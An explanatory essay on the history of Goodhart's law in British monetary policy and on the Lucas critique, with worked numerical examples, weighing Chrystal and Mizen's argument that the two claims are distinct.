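# Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique: Chrystal and Mizen's distinction

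## How Goodhart's law came out of British monetary policy

Goodhart's law is the claim that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Economists often pair it with the Lucas critique, in which the American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may change when the policy changes, so forecasts built on them fail. In a paper written in 2001 and published in 2003, K. Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen argued that the two claims are distinct because Goodhart's law is about the variables an authority uses to guide policy, while the Lucas critique is about forecasting. Goodhart was discussing the Bank of England's attempt to manage the economy through the quantity of money, and readers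 need that background to judge Chrystal and Mizen's argument.

### Steering by money

A monetary aggregate is a measured total of money. There are several, because no natural line separates money from assets that are nearly money. In Britain in the early 1970s, the narrow aggregate, M1, consisted of cash and current accounts. The broad aggregate, M3, also counted interest-bearing deposits, including the large "wholesale" deposits that companies placed with banks.

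Central banks cared about these totals because of the quantity equation, MV = PY. M is the stock of money, V its velocity (how many times a year the average pound changes hands), P the price level and Y real output, so PY is total spending in pounds. The equation is true by definition, since V is defined as PY divided by M. It is useful only if V is predictable. Then money that grows faster than output must push up prices, and slowing the growth of money will slow inflation.

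Economists test whether V is predictable with a demand-for-money equation, which estimates how much money people choose to hold given their incomes, the price level and the interest they could earn elsewhere. The version that Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, published from inside the Bank of England in September 1974 begins with the balances people would like to hold, M*:

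$$\ln M^*_t = a_0 + a_1 \ln Y_t + a_2 \ln P_t + a_3 \ln r_t$$

where r is an interest rate. People do not adjust at once. Each quarter they close a fixed fraction, 1 − γ, of the gap between what they hold and what they want, so last quarter's money stock enters the equation that the economist actually estimates:

$$\ln M_t = b_0 + b_1 \ln Y_t + b_2 \ln P_t + b_3 \ln r_t + \gamma \ln M_{t-1}, \qquad b_i = (1-\gamma)\,a_i$$

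A slightly refined form of this equation, estimated for M3 on data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, gave an income coefficient of 0.162 and a γ of 0.641. A 1% rise in real income therefore went with a rise in M3 of 0.16% in the same quarter and 0.45% in the long run (0.162/(1 − 0.641)). The income coefficient was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.123.

A central bank can influence inflation only indirectly, by setting interest rates and trading government debt, and the effects on spending may take a year or two to arrive. In the meantime it needs a control indicator, a variable that it can observe and steer and that has moved with the outcome it wants. If the bank sets a target value for the indicator, the indicator becomes an intermediate target between the bank's instruments and its final goal. Interest rates were the traditional indicator, but they mislead when people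 expect inflation. Goodhart and Crockett pointed out in *The importance of money* in June 1970 that nominal rates can rise while real rates, which allow for inflation, fall, so a policy can look tight when it is loose. This problem mattered in practice because British inflation that decade reached what Capie (2011), in *Competition and Credit Control*, calls its worst levels ever recorded. The growth of money looked like the better indicator.

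Britain also had to meet conditions set by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to which it turned for support after the devaluation of 1967. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes how the Fund worked out these conditions. Officials agreed forecasts of output, prices and interest rates with the borrowing country and used them in a demand-for-money equation to calculate the quantity of money consistent with those forecasts. They then subtracted the money expected to come in from abroad. The remainder became a quarterly ceiling on domestic credit, so any error in the equation would carry over into the ceiling. The country had to stay under the ceiling to draw the next part of its loan.

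### The estimates and the reform of 1971

British officials had little faith in such equations. The Radcliffe Report of 1959, the standard official statement on the subject, had denied that velocity was stable or even a useful concept. The Bank therefore asked Goodhart to examine the evidence with help from a colleague, Andrew Crockett. Their survey of British and American studies found that people held less money when interest rates rose, but estimates of the effect varied widely. A rise in rates from 4.0% to 4.4% might cut money balances by £150 million or £1,500 million, depending on the study. Still, Goodhart later described the British relationship as having looked "econometrically quite stable" for both narrow and broad money.

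The 1970 paper also contains two warnings that now seem prescient. Goodhart and Crockett wrote that established regularities might cease to apply if the authorities abruptly altered "the rules of the game". In an appendix they added that the relationship had been predictable in years when nobody was trying hard to control money, but that this did not guarantee it would stay predictable under serious attempts at control.

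In May 1971 the Bank of England issued a consultative document, *Competition and Credit Control*, which proposed to end two restrictions on competition between British banks. One was direct limits on lending, which had been in place more or less continuously since 1939. The other was a cartel through which the large high-street banks (the "clearing banks") fixed the interest they paid on deposits at two percentage points below the Bank's own rate. The Bank proposed to rely instead on interest rates and dealings in government debt. It used Goodhart's results as one of its arguments: if the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the authorities could restrain money by raising rates and did not need lending ceilings. The new system began in September. Some people inside the Bank had had misgivings. Goodhart (2014), in a work also titled *Competition and Credit Control*,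 recalls three internal notes from the autumn of 1969, one of them his own. Their common theme was that if the Bank abolished the ceilings and the cartel together, it would need to keep some power to stop banks from bidding against each other for deposits.

The clearing banks did bid, entering the wholesale market for the first time and beginning to issue certificates of deposit, tradable receipts for large deposits at market rates of interest. As late as March 1972 another Bank economist, L. D. D. Price, judged the equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche tested that judgement by comparing the predictions of equations fitted to the years before the reform with what happened in the ten quarters after it. The M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The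 error for companies' holdings of M3 passed 11% in the third quarter of 1973. The M1 equation did much better, with only two errors more than twice its standard error. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 rose by about 20%, M3 by about 75% and companies' M3 by about 100%.

Hacche attributed most of this to the reform. Broad money now paid a competitive return, so people wanted more of it at any given level of income. The equation for M1, which contains no interest-bearing time deposits, held up best, which is consistent with this explanation. Some of the growth was also artificial. Overdraft rates adjusted more slowly than wholesale rates, so at times a large company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money with another. This "round-tripping" inflated both loans and deposits. When Hacche added the rate on certificates of deposit to the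 equation, it was significant, but the other coefficients also changed, and he conceded that the new rate alone could not explain the errors.

Critics argued instead that lax policy had pushed more money into the economy than people wanted to hold. Hacche's best reply was to ask why, in that case, no excess had shown up in M1. The dispute continued. According to *A transactions demand for money*, another Bank of England article, the general view by 1978 was that every earlier equation had failed from about 1972, whichever definition of money one used. The article contested this view for M1.

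### The remark in Sydney

Goodhart also noticed that demand-for-money equations were performing badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. He recalled in *Whither Now?* that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever aggregate the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference on monetary economics that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975.

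Goodhart gave two papers there, "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street" and "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". The evidence suggests that the law first appeared in the second. A footnote to *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia*, compiled by the hosts, identifies that paper as the first reference to the law. Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018), in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, also trace the law to it, citing page 96 of the 1984 reprint. It is harder to establish what Goodhart said when he presented the papers, because the Reserve Bank published revised versions.

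The law's exact wording is less certain than where it first appeared. Writers usually quote the paper as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody tries to use it for control, and Goodhart (2006) repeats this version in an article on the European Central Bank. The 1997 memoir cites the same page 96 but says flatly that such a regularity "will collapse" whenever a government tries to use it for control. Hartmann and his co-editors print nearly the same sentence. The two versions cannot both be verbatim. The first is easier to defend because it asserts only a tendency, and "almost always" was the most Goodhart had observed.

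Most people know Goodhart's law from a sentence by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to McIntyre (2000), she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was examination results. The more a good degree becomes the expectation, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern's sentence is easier to remember and applies far more widely, but it omits Goodhart's "statistical regularity". His claim is about the relationship of money to incomes, prices and interest rates. That relationship could break down even while M3 remained an accurate count of deposits. Strathern's version locates the fault in the measure, and it applies even where nobody ever estimated a relationship that could break down.

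The British breakdown of 1971–73 is an awkward example of either sentence. A new set of rules for banks upset the M3 equation, when there was not yet any limit on M3 or the deposits inside it. Published targets for money came only in 1976. Pressure on the quantity itself came with what the Bank did next.

### The corset

In 1973 bank lending to the private sector grew by 33% and M3 by 28%. Late that year the government told the Bank to reduce money growth without raising interest rates further, which left only direct controls. Goodhart set out the options and helped to devise the one the Bank chose. It was officially called the supplementary special deposits scheme, and a colleague nicknamed it the corset.

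The corset penalised growth in banks' interest-bearing deposits. Under the first version, announced on 17 December 1973, a bank could let these deposits grow by 8% over six months without penalty. Beyond that, it had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England at no interest: 5% of the first percentage point, 25% of the next two and 50% of the rest. For example, if a bank paid 12% on a £100 deposit in the top band, it had to leave £50 idle and earn 24% on the other £50 just to cover the interest. Banks therefore stopped bidding hard for deposits, which was the scheme's purpose.

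The banks' customers still wanted to borrow, however. A company could instead write a bill, a promise to pay on a fixed date, and its bank could guarantee the bill for a fee. An investor who would otherwise have bought a certificate of deposit bought the bill instead. This gave the company its money and the investor a safe asset that was just as easy to sell, without creating a deposit. The bill appeared neither in the total that the corset penalised nor in sterling M3, the version of M3 that became the official target in December 1976.

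Suppose spending and a monetary aggregate have grown at the same rate for years, so the authority uses the aggregate to estimate spending. Spending is growing at 10%, and the authority, wanting 6%, limits the aggregate's growth to 6%. Banks then move business worth 4 percentage points into instruments that statisticians do not count. If both measures start at 100, the aggregate ends the year at 106, the uncounted instruments add 4, and spending reaches 110. The authority sees 6% growth in the aggregate and believes it has succeeded. An economist who returns to the old equation finds that velocity has risen by nearly 4% (110/106 = 1.038), which incomes and interest rates cannot explain. If the authority now tightens the limit to 3% and banks shift 7 points instead of 4, the aggregate's growth falls to 3% while spending still grows at 10%.

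In practice, the offset was partial and grew over time. According to the Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, bank-guaranteed bills held outside the banking system rose from about £350 million before the first corset to £500 million at its end. They reached nearly £2,700 million during the third and longest corset, from June 1978 to June 1980. Banks also learned to build up deposits when they expected the corset to return, so that they would start from a higher base. By February 1978 a Treasury minister had told Parliament that the scheme might return without notice and with a backdated base (Hansard, 1978).

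Goodhart thought the first corset "worked rather well", and M3 growth slowed sharply after it. It is hard to say how much the corset contributed, because the government announced spending cuts on the same day and the economy soon turned down. The Bank of England acknowledged that a temporary control can have real effects, since new markets cost money to set up and people need time to learn to use them. The third corset lasted long enough for people to learn, and after Britain abolished its exchange controls in October 1979, depositors and borrowers could also go to banks abroad. The month after the scheme ended, bills held outside the banks fell by £1,000 million and private deposits rose by £3,000 million, as business that had gone uncounted was counted again.

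The authorities could have added the bills to the official definition of money, and financial analysts included them in their own "adjusted" sterling M3. But the Bank doubted that bringing the bills under the corset would have helped. It expected that companies would then lend to one another and issue bills with no bank's name on them, which would have been even harder to measure.

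## Why the Lucas critique says forecasts fail when policy changes

When the corset changed the terms on which banks did business, banks and their customers changed their behaviour. Lucas had circulated a first version of his 1976 critique seven months before the Bank of England announced the corset. He argued that such changes in behaviour undermine the way economists use statistical models to advise governments. He criticised the large Keynesian models of the American economy, which implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

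### The argument

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, began by writing down what users of these models assumed:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices, employment), x stands for the variables set outside the model, including policy variables such as tax rates, and ε is a random shock. F is the form of the equations. θ is the set of numbers in those equations that economists estimate from past data, such as how much households spend out of an extra dollar of income. To evaluate a policy, an economist assumes a future path for x and calculates what happens to y. This works only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

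Lucas's first premise is that the equations describe decision rules, the best responses people can find to their circumstances. Most of these decisions depend on the future. A firm buying a machine has to guess how the machine's profits will be taxed, so its rule for investing contains a forecast of tax policy. Lucas's second premise is that the best rule changes when the thing people are forecasting starts to behave differently. If the government adopts a new policy regime, meaning a new systematic way of acting rather than a single new action, a firm that keeps its old forecasting habits will make avoidable mistakes. Because θ describes the rules people followed under the old regime, it will change when the regime does.

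Lucas expressed this by giving policy an equation of its own and making behaviour depend on it:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

G is the policy rule and λ is its parameters, such as how far a central bank raises interest rates for each point of inflation. η is the part of policy that follows no rule. Writing θ(λ) instead of θ means that the behavioural parameters depend on the policy parameters. A change in λ therefore alters both the path of x and how people respond to it. The standard simulation includes only the change in x.

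One of Lucas's examples shows how large the omission can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how American firms' investment responds to tax incentives, implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often use an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, as a temporary stimulus, and firms hurry to buy before it ends. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, and considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. Introducing this credit would raise the capital stock firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method implies. If firms expected the credit to come and go almost every year, the ratio would be about seven. Lucas thought realistic delays in investment would reduce these figures somewhat.

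Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, and they adjusted the intercepts when recent errors were all in one direction. If θ drifts a little each quarter, a forecaster who does this will be nearly right about the next quarter but may be badly wrong about the next decade. A good short-term record is therefore no evidence that a model can be used to compare policies. Better estimation would not help either, because Lucas's objection applies even if an economist knows θ exactly under the old regime.

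### A Phillips-curve example

The relationship most in dispute was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that unemployment, u, depends on how far inflation, π, exceeds the rate people expected, πᵉ:

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For years inflation has varied around 2%, and people expect 2%. Substituting πᵉ = 2 gives

$$u = 6 - 0.5\pi$$

An economist who plots the past data will find this line, and it will fit well. It shows 5% unemployment at 2% inflation and forecasts 3% unemployment at 6% inflation. The government likes the look of 3% and moves to a regime of 6% inflation. At first the forecast is right. Then people notice and come to expect 6%, and the line becomes

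$$u = 8 - 0.5\pi$$

Unemployment is back at 5%, but inflation is three times as high. The line's intercept has moved from 6 to 8, although the original equation has not changed. If the government returns to 2% inflation while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%, rather than the 5% predicted by the old line.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued that permanent changes in inflation would not alter average unemployment. Economists had tested this idea by simulating higher inflation in the major models, and the results contradicted it in every case. Lucas considered these tests irrelevant because the simulations held fixed the parameters that Friedman and Phelps expected to change.

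Lucas's own version of the curve explains where it comes from. Sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When the price rises, they cannot tell whether demand has shifted towards their product, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. They allow for both possibilities, and across the economy output departs from its trend by

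$$\theta\beta(p - \bar{p}), \qquad \theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where p is the logarithm of the price level and p̄ the level people expected. β measures sellers' willingness to shift production from one period to another. In θ, which is now a single fraction, τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, θ is 1/2. If an erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to 1/4, because sellers learn that a higher price is usually just inflation. The slope of the curve therefore depends on policy as well. In the numerical example only the intercept moved, because the new regime raised average inflation without making it less predictable.

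### What economists can still forecast

Lucas's remedy was to build models from people's preferences, the available technology and the constraints on what people can spend and produce, because policy does not alter these. In the Phillips curve, β is such a parameter, since it depends on tastes and factors such as how easily goods can be stored. The economist then specifies a policy rule, works out what people who understand the rule would forecast, and derives their behaviour. To evaluate another rule, she changes λ and repeats the derivation, which also changes θ. Economists usually assume rational expectations when they do this, meaning that people make the best forecasts they can with the information they have.

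In the numerical example, the equation with πᵉ in it is structural, meaning it stays the same when the regime changes. If people's expectations match the regime's average inflation, the economist can use it to forecast 5% unemployment under a 6% inflation regime before anyone has lived under one.

The method works only if people know the rule. When policy changes through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people find out about the change gradually, and Lucas saw no way to predict how their behaviour would shift in the meantime. He concluded that economists can compare policy rules but cannot evaluate improvised policy, and that governments wishing to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

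The remedy changed how economists build models. Keynesian models related totals such as consumption and income to each other. In *Lucas and Sargent Revisited*, Cochrane (2014) describes the newer "equilibrium" models as starting from individuals who weigh all their decisions together within a budget, so anyone who wants to consume more and save more must work more or hold less money. According to Sargent (2025), Lucas's collaborator, such models now underlie much of applied dynamic economics. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, took a simpler approach. It kept two existing models and let only the expectations in them respond to the policy rule.

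### How large is the shift?

Lucas showed that θ will change with policy, but not by how much. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) shows that most of his Keynesian opponents based their opposition on this limitation. Franco Modigliani had no objection to the critique in principle. Alan Blinder called the criticisms "absolutely correct" but ranked them among many problems that applied economists live with. Lucas agreed, writing with Sargent in 1979 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question.

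The Keynesians looked for shifts and mostly found none. Blinder found no significant change between 1955 and 1987 in how American inflation depended on past inflation, which was his stand-in for expectations. Olivier Blanchard studied the years after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker adopted money-supply targets and a much tighter policy. He re-estimated a leading model's Phillips curve, adding one year of data at a time, and it barely changed until at least 1982. The equation linking long-term to short-term interest rates did shift, much as Lucas would have expected. Robert Gordon and Stephen King found a break in 1967 in the rule governing money growth, but none in the equation for inflation.

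Later studies found that the Volcker disinflation reduced output by about as much, for each point that inflation fell, as estimates from the late 1970s had implied. Bennett McCallum replied that Lucas's argument concerns policy changes that people find credible, and that many people may have doubted the Federal Reserve's resolve. That is a fair reading of Lucas, but unless somebody measures credibility independently, the same reply can explain away any equation that doesn't shift when policy changes.

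The Keynesians had another explanation for the models' poor forecasts in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. Otto Eckstein simulated seven kinds of shock, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy, and only the rise in energy prices reproduced both problems. In a 1982 letter to Stanley Fischer, Lucas separated the question of whether shifting parameters seriously damage policy evaluation from whether they caused the forecasting errors of the 1970s. Eckstein's result is evidence about the second question, but it doesn't show what would happen if a government relied on the Phillips curve to choose its inflation rate.

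Econometricians meanwhile developed a more formal test, for a property called super exogeneity. They estimate one equation for behaviour, such as the demand for money, and another for the process that generates one of its explanatory variables, such as the interest rate. If the interest-rate process clearly changes at some date and the behavioural equation does not, the critique does not apply to that equation over that period. Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed such tests in 1992 and concluded that the critique fails in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the articles citing Lucas's paper in a large citation index and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They illustrated their case with British money demand, a relationship that the Bank of England had relied on twenty years earlier and found unreliable.

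However, the tests may be too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super-exogeneity test to a theoretical model in which the critique matters a great deal. The test could not detect the problem in small samples, which are usually all that macroeconomists have. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a related flaw in standard stability tests, which assume that random shocks are equally variable before and after the policy change. When a new policy also alters that variability, the tests wrongly indicate that the parameters have stayed constant. These results make the earlier findings much weaker evidence against the critique, though they do not show that actual shifts were large.

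### Is the remedy any safer?

A model that includes preferences and technology can also break down if it misdescribes what people want or how they form expectations. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) compared backward-looking and forward-looking models on American data from 1966 to 1997. In their backward-looking model, inflation and output depended on past values. Their forward-looking models were based on the theory of optimising behaviour and assumed rational expectations. When they split the data at known changes in Federal Reserve policy, they could not reject stability for the backward-looking model, but they rejected it for the forward-looking ones, overwhelmingly for the simplest. When they instead estimated the break date from the data, the backward-looking model also failed, though far less badly.

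This counts against the remedy, but the simplest forward-looking model was a poor example of its kind. Its predictions of inflation had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation even in the years used to estimate it. Its failure shows that deriving an equation from theory does not make it structural. Estrella and Fuhrer caution that the backward-looking model might not survive a larger change of policy than the United States had tried. The economist David Glasner, on his blog Uneasy Money (*All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, 2015), accepts the critique as a valid warning but finds it "mind-boggling" that Lucas's followers exempt their own models, which assume that people correctly anticipate future prices.

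Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, recast the critique as a problem from control engineering. Let inflation depend on past inflation and on the interest rate, i, which the central bank sets in response to inflation:

$$\pi_{t+1} = a\pi_t + b\,i_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad i_t = f\pi_t$$

Substituting the rule into the first equation gives

$$\pi_{t+1} = (a + bf)\,\pi_t + \varepsilon_t$$

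An economist who regresses inflation on its own past estimates a + bf. With a = 0.9, b = −0.4 and f = 0.5, the estimate is 0.7. If the bank responds more strongly and f rises to 1.5, the estimate falls to 0.3, although a and b have not changed. The estimate can also stay the same when a, b and f all change. With a = 1.0, b = −0.2 and f = 1.5, it is 0.7 again. Chatelain and Ralf therefore think that the stable equations the Keynesians found prove little.

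Chatelain and Ralf's answer is to estimate a, b and f separately, using changes in interest rates that were not responses to inflation. This is difficult because central banks raise rates when inflation is rising, so high rates often precede high inflation in the data, and the estimate of b can have the wrong sign. They add that modelling households' preferences does not remove the difficulty, because households also respond to the economy and their responses are just as hard to disentangle.

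They accuse Lucas of declaring the problem insoluble in principle, but the sentence they quote is about whether officials using their own judgement might outperform any rule. He called forecasting under known rules "entirely operational", and the rules in his notation respond to the state of the economy, as theirs do. Their version also holds a and b fixed when f changes, whereas Lucas expected people's responses to change as well. In the unemployment example, an economist could measure the effect of surprise inflation exactly, at −0.5, and still wrongly forecast 3% unemployment, because the intercept's move from 6 to 8 can't be predicted from that measurement.

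## What Chrystal and Mizen distinguished, and whether it holds

By the mid-1980s some economists were treating Goodhart's law as a consequence of Lucas's argument. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, inferred from that argument that an authority may cause a relationship between aggregates to break down by trying to exploit it, and cited Goodhart's law as an example.

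Chrystal and Mizen read Goodhart's law as a claim about control indicators such as M3, and the Lucas critique as a claim about forecasts of what will happen when policy changes. They drew this distinction in "Goodhart's Law: Its Origins, Meaning and Implications for Monetary Policy", written for a conference in Goodhart's honour at the Bank of England in November 2001. Mizen edited the conference papers, and this one became chapter 8 (pages 221–243) of *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice* (2003).

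If the claims are distinct, an indicator should be able to fail when someone tries to control it, even if everyone behaves as before, and a forecast should be able to fail even if nobody is trying to control an indicator. Two invented cases test this.

### A correlation that disappears while behaviour stays the same

Suppose that spending depends on money and on random noise:

$$\text{spending} = \text{money} + \text{noise}$$

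All three are percentage deviations from trend. Money has a standard deviation of 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are independent. The correlation between money and spending is then

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} = 0.95$$

A central bank sees this correlation and decides to stabilise spending by stabilising money. It succeeds in holding the standard deviation of money to 0.1. The correlation falls to

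$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2}} = 0.10$$

Nobody has changed their behaviour, and an extra 1% of money still adds 1% to spending. The correlation has disappeared because money now varies too little to explain changes in spending. An economist with forty quarters of data from before the policy could estimate the effect of money as 1, with a standard error of about 0.05. With forty quarters from afterwards, the standard error would be about 1.6, too large to distinguish the effect from zero.

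The result is stranger if the bank can predict the shocks. Suppose it adjusts money to offset four-fifths of each one. Spending then moves by the remaining fifth, always in the opposite direction to money. The economist would find a perfect negative correlation and a slope of −0.25, when the true effect is still +1. Economists call this problem "Milton Friedman's thermostat". A good thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days and keeps the room at the same temperature, so someone who compared fuel use with indoor temperature might conclude that the furnace had no effect on the temperature.

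The economist Noah Smith made the connection to Goodhart in a blog post, *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013). Smith accepts a narrow version of the law, in which financial assets become unreliable indicators of economic trends once a government tries to regulate them. He points out that this can happen even if people have no expectations about the future, as long as the policy works.

This supports Chrystal and Mizen, but it doesn't fit what Goodhart observed very well. In the example, the bank succeeds in steadying spending, whose standard deviation falls from 3.2 to 1.0. The old equation still predicts spending as well as before, with a typical error of 1. But the M3 equation predicted badly after 1971, which a lack of variation in money alone cannot explain.

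A control can also break an equation outright when the indicator never caused the outcome. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a teaching text from Lancaster University, imagines a government that notices a correlation between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later. Wanting fewer births, it restricts the sale of rings. The equation predicts a fall in births, but couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and births continue as before. Ring sales had been a sign of couples' plans for children, and the restriction didn't change those plans. Couples didn't need to form a view about future policy to get round it.

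### A forecast that fails with no indicator to steer

Lucas used household consumption as one of his examples, drawing on Friedman's theory that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. Suppose a government has often cut taxes for a single year, and households have spread each £100 they received over roughly ten years, spending £10 in the first. Economists who observed this would estimate that people spend 10% of a tax cut in the first year.

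The government now makes a permanent cut worth £10 billion a year, and its economists use the 10% figure to forecast £1 billion of extra spending. But a household that expects another £100 every year doesn't need to spread the first £100 over later years, so it spends £90. Extra spending comes to £9 billion. Households are as patient as before and reason in the same way, but the 10% figure held only under the old policy.

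Suppose too that the government cut taxes to keep an election promise and had no target for spending. The forecast still failed, even though the government was not using the 10% relationship to control anything. So the Lucas critique applies even without a control indicator, as Chrystal and Mizen's distinction requires.

A small change to the story makes the distinction less secure. If the government had cut taxes in order to raise spending by £1 billion, it would have been using an observed regularity for control, and the regularity would have collapsed. That fits Goodhart's sentence exactly, even though the story still has no indicator like M3. The tax case therefore separates the two claims only if Goodhart's law is about indicators, as it was in the monetary episodes that prompted it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that both claims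 began as specific ones and that later writers have interpreted Goodhart's so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous. Much of the disagreement about whether the two claims are the same comes from how widely Goodhart's law is interpreted.

In practice, it is also hard to know whether a forecast failed for Lucas's reason. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, attributes forecast failure to large unanticipated shifts in the fixed parts of a model, such as its averages and trends. If house prices had risen sharply in the year of the tax cut, households might have saved less regardless of what they thought about taxes. To attribute the failure to the policy change, an economist would need evidence that spending depended on whether households expected the cut to last, for instance that those who expected a later government to reverse it spent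 less.

### Evasion by people who understand the rule

The two claims describe the same event when people evade a target because they know how the authority will treat them. The corset was such a case, and a simple model of it shows how the descriptions fit together. Suppose that banks can move s percentage points of their business into forms that the official aggregate omits. Each point they move saves them a penalty t. Moving business has a cost that rises faster the more they move, and the total is (c/2)s². Banks gain ts − (c/2)s², which is greatest when

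$$s = \frac{t}{c}$$

If total business is growing at 10%, the aggregate grows at

$$10 - \frac{t}{c}$$

With no penalty, the aggregate and total business grow together, so an economist will find a stable relationship between them. With c = 0.5, banks move 4 points when the penalty is 2 and 7 points when it is 3.5, while total business grows as fast as before.

Goodhart's law describes the collapse, since the aggregate stopped tracking business when the authority put pressure on it. In Lucas's terms, the authority changed its rule, t, and the relationship depended on that rule. His remedy also applies, because the cost parameter c is structural and an economist who knew it could have predicted the evasion before the penalty took effect. Hennessy and Goodhart do something similar in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) for prediction algorithms whose inputs people can manipulate at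 a cost. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a mathematical paper on scoring people's reports, also derives the shift in behaviour exactly and then chooses the scoring regime to account for it.

The cost of responding also determines how strong a policy can be before an indicator stops working. If banks had to pay a fixed sum to set up a new market, a small penalty would not be worth avoiding, and the old relationship would survive. The Reserve Bank of Australia's paper makes this point about policy changes generally. It adds that a series of small changes can eventually give people enough reason to adapt, and that innovation makes adapting cheaper. A central bank could therefore find its indicator reliable when it tests a mild policy, only for the indicator to become unreliable later.

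The same paper cites a 1985 study by Andersen, who compared monetary aggregates across developed economies. In each country, the targeted aggregate was related to the economy differently from the others. The paper takes this to suggest that people responded differently to an aggregate because it was a target.

That is plausible, but central banks did not choose their targets at random. In *Goodhart's law*, an entry for *The Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (2015), Goodhart says that each country tended to choose the aggregate whose past relationship to nominal income appeared most stable. Suppose that five aggregates all predict spending equally badly, with a typical error of 2%. In a short run of data, one of them will look better by luck, with an error of perhaps 1.5%. If the central bank picks that one and its error returns to 2%, the chosen aggregate will have deteriorated most even though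 nobody has changed their behaviour. Luck of this kind cannot explain why a targeted aggregate would end up with larger errors than the rest, so comparing its later errors with theirs would best separate the two explanations. The comparison would still need to allow for other disturbances of the period, including the oil shock and the property boom and bust.

In *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law*, Takeda and Ueda (2005) tried to derive the law using Lucas's method. They estimated how the Bank of Japan set interest rates between 1968 and 1995, allowing for switches between a regime in which it took account of money growth and one in which it responded mainly to inflation. They then put these rules into a model in which households buy some goods with cash and others on credit. In the model, velocity changes when the regime changes, even though household preferences stay the same. The model reproduced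 the variability of Japanese velocity, but not its long decline. The result is suggestive at best, because they treated a negative link between money growth and interest rates as the sign that money was a target. A bank with a money target would normally raise rates when money grew too fast, which would make the link positive.

### Does either claim contain the other?

Goodhart says that his law "encapsulates the core of the Lucas critique" but is "rather more general". His encyclopedia entry describes that core as the idea that changing the control mechanism will change the behaviour of the people under control, because they now have an incentive to meet the target. The law goes further, he argues, because the authorities also want to look successful. They may change their own conduct, or knowingly let the people they regulate manipulate the figures. He grants that the law lacked the deeper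 analysis behind Lucas's argument, and says that others, including Chrystal and Mizen, "dignified" it.

The point about authorities adds to Lucas's argument, which does not cover a government that misleads itself or its voters about whether its rule is working.

Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, found British officials doing something close to what Goodhart describes. They drew on official documents and more than 100 interviews, covering the early 1990s to the mid-2010s. They examined three cases in detail: "protected" budgets, public–private partnerships and changes in accounting rules. Officials usually put an item of spending into whichever category looked better. They had a reason to count as much as possible inside a protected budget, and as little as possible under administration or debt. With such incentives, a rise in the reported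 figure may reflect more spending, more relabelling or both, and the figure is no longer comparable with earlier ones. Hood and Piotrowska excluded anything clearly illegal or clearly for personal gain, so this was not fraud in the ordinary sense. It also did not show up in the standard international indicator of fiscal gimmickry, which compares changes in a government's debt with its deficits and on which Britain's average was close to zero.

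Some of this behaviour still fits Lucas's argument. A spending department that relabels its budget to satisfy a Treasury rule is in the same position as a bank under the corset. Goodhart's extension matters most where the body that sets the target also benefits from reporting success, as a government does when it keeps a project off its balance sheet.

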